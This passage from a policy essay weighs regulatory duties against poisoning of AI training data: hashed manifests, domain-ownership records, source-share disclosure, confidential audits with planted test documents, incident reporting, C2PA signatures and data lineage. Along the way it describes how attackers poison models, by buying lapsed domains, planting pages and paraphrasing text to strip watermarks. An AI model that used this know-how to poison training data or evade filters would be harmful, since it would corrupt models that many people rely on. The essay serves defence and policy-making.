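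The method can't show that a developer listed everything it trained on, because the developer could leave out an embarrassing dataset and commit to the rest. To catch the omission, an auditor would have to compare the manifest with the logs of the training run.

Like the hash checks described earlier, a manifest stops only swapped files. It is more useful in an investigation. If a developer learns that a site belongs to a propaganda network, the developer can use the manifest to find every page taken from that site and see which models were trained on those pages. For a Wikipedia article, the entry could include the revision number, so that investigators can find the account that made the edit.

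But a manifest doesn't contain the text. If the hobbyist's page about pruning has disappeared, the developer can use its hash to check that somebody else's copy is the right one, but needs a stored copy of the corpus to recover the text. Storing text is also cheap. At about four bytes per token, the 5.93 trillion tokens of the Dolma 3 mix take up about 24 terabytes, which costs roughly $500 a month at two cents per gigabyte. Image collections can be more than ten times larger.

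*Copyright and AI training data* (Buick, 2025) cites a Washington Post investigation which reported that many AI companies keep no internal records of their training data, because the records could become evidence of copyright or privacy violations. A duty to keep records would affect these companies most, and they would probably resist it hardest.

### Domain records and source shares

A regulator could require crawlers to save the public registration details of each domain when they visit it. Developers could then routinely check for lapsed domains, although this check could still miss domains sold directly to a new owner.

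Registration records are less useful for identifying who runs a site, because registrars hide most individuals' names and anyone can register through a company. The records may still show that dozens of apparently separate sites share a server or appeared on the same day. This could have helped connect the Pravda sites, whose operators did little to hide the similarities. It wouldn't have exposed the Hanover Institute, which had only one website.

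Outsiders could judge a model's exposure to poisoning better if developers disclosed how much of the training data came from each source, rather than just a list of domains. Open Future (2024), a European think tank on digital policy, proposed that developers publish a weighted list of the top 5% of domains, or the top 100,000, for each type of content, and describe how their crawlers choose starting points and links. Orr notes that nobody outside the leading companies currently knows how their crawlers choose pages.

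However, domain names are a poor guide to who can write on a page. The share of tokens from pages where strangers can post without an account would be a more useful measure of exposure to poisoning. Developers should calculate it after repeating their preferred pages in the training data. If such open pages make up 1% of a corpus and the developer includes them seven times and everything else once, their share of the training data rises to 6.6%.

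Disclosure of this kind would not stop an attack by itself, but it might encourage a developer to strip comments rather than publish an unflattering number. It would also let customers choose a less exposed model.

### Audits and incident reports

An auditor could examine what a company won't publish. The EU's AI Office already has much of the power it would need to do this. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, lists its three main powers as demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrections. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de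 sécurité*.

None of these accounts mentions questions about poisoned training data. According to the Commission's notice, the AI Office also won't check whether specific content was in a corpus when it supervises the public summaries. That makes sense for copyright, where the office would otherwise have to make millions of individual checks, but searching for poisoned data requires examining specific content.

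A poisoning audit could begin by secretly adding 300 harmless marked documents to the material entering a developer's filters. If the filters caught only 99% of such documents, they would have about a 5% chance of removing all 300. An auditor who saw them remove all 300 could therefore be fairly confident that their catch rate is above 99%. By the earlier calculation, a cautious developer would need about that rate against 10,000 planted documents. The auditor would also have to measure how much clean text the filters removed, since a filter that rejects everything would pass the first test.

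The result would apply only to the kinds of poison the auditor planted. Filters that remove gibberish may miss a well-written false claim about a medicine, and an auditor can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of.

Martino Lena and Orr argue that facts about data and tests are not enough, because the important decisions stay hidden. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of the choices developers make, such as when to stop testing, to make those choices visible without dictating them. Orr wants to know why developers include a dataset as well as what is in it. In a poisoning audit, this would mean asking why a developer kept readers' comments or what false-alarm rate it was willing to accept. A company can give a polished answer afterwards, so auditors would do better to look for records from the time of the decision.

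The AI Act also has reporting duties, but they begin only after a serious incident has caused harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer who finds 10,000 planted pages and removes them before training has no such incident to report, although competitors who use the same Common Crawl archive may have the same pages. A poisoning rule should require developers to report these discoveries, confidentially at first, so that others can remove the pages before the attacker learns they have been found.

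The AI Office has also opened a public complaint tool and a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to Yicai's Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The whistleblower channel might matter most for poisoning, because often only employees know what a company found in its data and decided to keep.

### Legal protection with conditions

Governments could also make legal protection for scraping conditional on keeping a time-stamped manifest, checking hashes and reporting poisoning. A legislature could add these conditions to ITIF's proposed safe harbour, whose current conditions concern opt-outs, personal information and general disclosure.

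If the law lets developers copy public pages without asking, it can require them to keep records of what they copied. This requirement would be easier to enforce than a general duty of care, because developers who wanted the law's protection would have to produce the records. Under a duty of care, the regulator would have to prove negligence.

A conditional safe harbour works only where developers need the protection. In the United States, a developer who expects to win on fair use might ignore a safe harbour with expensive conditions. Japan's exception already permits training without such conditions, so developers there would be worse off if the government added them. If one country alone imposed strict conditions, companies might move their crawling to another, although the EU could apply its rule to any model sold in Europe, as it tries to do with opt-outs.

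If one missing log entry turned lawful training into mass copyright infringement, a clerical mistake could ruin a small developer, and authors would collect damages for a security failure that did not harm them. A proportionate rule would fine the developer or withdraw the protection only after serious or repeated failures.

### Which duties address which attacks

| Duty | Could stop | Could help investigate | Main weakness |
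|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed, time-stamped manifest | Files swapped after a lapsed domain changes hands | Any planted document the developer later identifies | Records a page that was already poisoned as valid |
| Stored copy of the corpus | Nothing directly | Deleted comments, brief Wikipedia edits, vanished propaganda | Conflicts with copyright and privacy rules |
| Domain-ownership records | Reuse of lapsed domains | Networks of related sites | Hidden owners and direct sales |
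| Source shares | Nothing directly | How exposed a model is to comments or propaganda | May help attackers choose targets |
| Confidential audit | Attacks that the auditor tests, if the developer then improves its filters | Any attack that left records | Misses unfamiliar attacks |
| Incident reporting | The same attack on other developers | Campaigns across many sites | Covers only what somebody notices |
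| Conditional protection for scraping | Whatever its conditions would stop | Whatever its conditions would record | Weak where developers don't need it |

Most of these duties help investigate attacks more than they prevent them. They could still deter some attackers, because a higher chance of getting caught makes poisoning less profitable. In the earlier example of the pruning-tool seller, raising that chance from 2% to 5% turned a profit into a loss. The same increase would do little to deter a propagandist whose own government protects them.

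### Signed content and data lineage

A developer's records start when its crawler collects the content, but digital signatures could extend them back to whoever published it. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A C2PA credential contains statements about a file, such as which camera or program made it, along with a hash of the file and a signature. If somebody changes the file, the hash no longer matches. Editing software that follows the standard adds a new signed entry and keeps a link to the old one.

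A signature could protect the captioned photograph of an apple tree in an image dataset. A downloader would accept the picture only if it was signed with the same key as before. A certificate that only proves control of the domain would not be enough, because anyone who bought the lapsed domain could get one.

Signatures are much less common on ordinary web text. The encryption that most websites use confirms that a crawler has connected to the right domain, but it doesn't sign the page, so the developer can't use it to prove to anyone later where the page came from. For that, a publisher would have to sign each article separately. Extraction programs also change the text by removing menus and layout, so the developer would have to verify the signature before extraction and record what the program removed.

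Platforms strip provenance credentials from many pictures when people upload them, and most web content has never had any. A developer who accepted only signed content would exclude nearly every hobbyist. Giving more weight to signed content would encourage attackers to sign theirs.

The EU's marking rules are instead meant to show whether a machine made the content. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems released from 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, while older ones had until 2 December 2026. Yicai reports that OpenAI uses both C2PA credentials and SynthID, an invisible watermark, and plans to extend its marking to text as standards mature.

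Marks like these could help a developer remove machine-written pages, including cheaply produced propaganda. But somebody who wants to poison a model can generate text with an open model that adds no mark, or paraphrase marked text to remove the mark. An unmarked page could therefore still be machine-written or hostile. Many honest people also use AI to tidy their English, so a mark doesn't show that a page is hostile.

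Data lineage covers what happens after collection. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes any process in terms of things, activities and the people or organisations responsible. For the pruning page, the record might show that an extraction program turned the saved page into plain text, a filter scored the text, a language model rewrote it and the developer used the result seven times. Croissant, a newer format for describing machine-learning datasets, can include hashes of the files.

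Lineage matters when text is rewritten, because paraphrasing can preserve a false claim about shears while removing every exact match with the original. An investigator who searched for the attacker's wording would find nothing unless the rewritten version was linked to the original.

### Would published sources help attackers?

An attacker who knows which sites a developer favours can concentrate on those. Developers have cited security as a reason for secrecy before, though usually security against other threats. OpenAI named the main sources for GPT-3 in 2020 but gave only a brief description for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Buick recounts that OpenAI's chief scientist later explained the safety concern as the risk that careless or malicious people would build powerful models of their own.

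Open Future's *Gutting AI transparency in the name of deregulation will not help Europe* (2025) argues that industry's security objections lack specifics, and suggests that companies mainly want to avoid scrutiny and lawsuits. It accepts that disclosure could create real risks in special circumstances.

Publishing a list of the domains behind a language model would let an attacker search it for lapsed domains worth buying. In their study of image datasets, Carlini and colleagues could find such domains because the published datasets included every address. Buying a domain would not change text that the developer had already copied, but the next crawl might return to the same domains and give them the same weight as before.

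Much of the information is already public, though. Developers are widely known to use Common Crawl and Wikipedia, so an attacker who wants to reach many models would start there anyway. Naming the version of a past crawl would give an attacker almost no help, since nobody can add pages to it any more.

The sensible compromise is to publish enough for investigators to trace past poisoning, but withhold details that would help attackers plan. Developers could disclose their sources some months after releasing a model, once they have checked the list for lapsed domains. They could give the exact weight of each site, the filter settings and the dates of future crawls only to an auditor. Researchers could not check everything themselves, but they would still learn far more than they can from most current summaries.

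### The burden on small and open developers

Keeping detailed provenance records costs a small developer proportionally more than a large one. Buick warns that requiring accurate titles and authors for every item could drive out smaller companies and concentrate the market, because this information is often missing from web pages or incorrect.

The EU summaries suggest that at least some small developers can cope with transparency rules. Pleias, Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 got better grades than the leading commercial models. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, concludes that well-funded companies should be able to do the same. Open Future adds that developers with good internal records already have almost all the necessary information.

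This evidence is limited because the developers with top grades had already chosen to be open, and because filling in a template costs much less than a full audit. A volunteer project that can publish a good summary might still be unable to afford an independent test of its filters.

Regulators could reduce this burden by making duties depend on the source of the data. A manifest needs no titles or authors, and a crawler can produce most of it automatically. A developer who starts from Common Crawl could refer to the archive's own records, which already include the address, date and a hash of each captured page. Researchers have found two different files with the same hash under the older hash function that Common Crawl uses. A regulator might therefore want Common Crawl to add a stronger one, which would serve every small developer that depends on the archive.

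Audits and incident reports make more sense for widely used models, where a successful attack would affect more people. A threshold based only on training computation could miss a small team's open model that thousands of companies had built into their products. Thresholds should therefore also depend on how many people use a model.

### Copies that the law says to delete

A duty to keep the corpus can conflict with the rules that allowed developers to collect it. The EU's Article 4 exception lets people keep copies for as long as text and data mining requires. It is unclear whether this covers copies kept for years in case someone finds poisoned data. In the United States, the court in *Bartz* ruled against Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books. A court might be more lenient about lawfully scraped pages stored only for security, but no ruling settles this.

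The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and people can often ask for their data to be deleted. If someone deletes a comment about an illness, a developer that has stored a copy will still have it. A stored corpus containing names, old forum posts and medical stories is also a tempting target for thieves.

An explicit legal duty would resolve some of this, because the GDPR allows processing that the law requires. The law would have to state the purpose of the duty, allow access only to investigators and set a date for deletion, perhaps a few years after the developer withdraws the model. The developer could also delete a document on request and keep only its manifest entry, though the web address in that entry may identify somebody.

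Another possibility is to store fewer copies. Buick describes "gated access", in which outsiders apply to see restricted parts of a dataset and the owner checks their credentials. Burden and colleagues suggest that a trusted body, such as an international organisation, could hold datasets of human-written text and charge for access. Their aim is to promote competition, but the same body could also keep reference copies for poisoning investigations, so that hundreds of developers would not each need their own archive. This would put a large amount of sensitive material in one place, which would need better protection than most archives have.

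### True origins and false claims

A perfect record of origin doesn't guarantee that the content is true. RT could sign every article it publishes, and the signatures would correctly show that RT wrote them. The pruning-tool seller could sign its invented reviews under its real name. Conversely, the hobbyist's advice may be excellent even though nobody knows who the hobbyist is.

A regulator could require developers to remove falsehoods, but somebody would have to decide what is false. China's standard shows the danger, since a government that screens sources for harmful content can also remove criticism of itself. Developers would have the same problem on a smaller scale whenever experts disagree or the facts change.

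Provenance records are useful even when nobody has ruled on whether a claim is true. If fifty sites repeat a claim and records show that one organisation runs them all, a developer can count them as one source. If a publisher turns out to have invented its experts, the developer can reconsider everything else from that publisher. Provenance records also make Alber and colleagues' medical check more useful, because a false answer about a drug could lead developers to other pages from the same source.

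These benefits don't require everyone to sign their real name. A record can be tied to a page, a domain or a long-standing pseudonym without identifying the person behind it. A rule that demanded legal names would exclude dissidents, patients and many ordinary forum users, while a well-funded propagandist could hire someone willing to sign.
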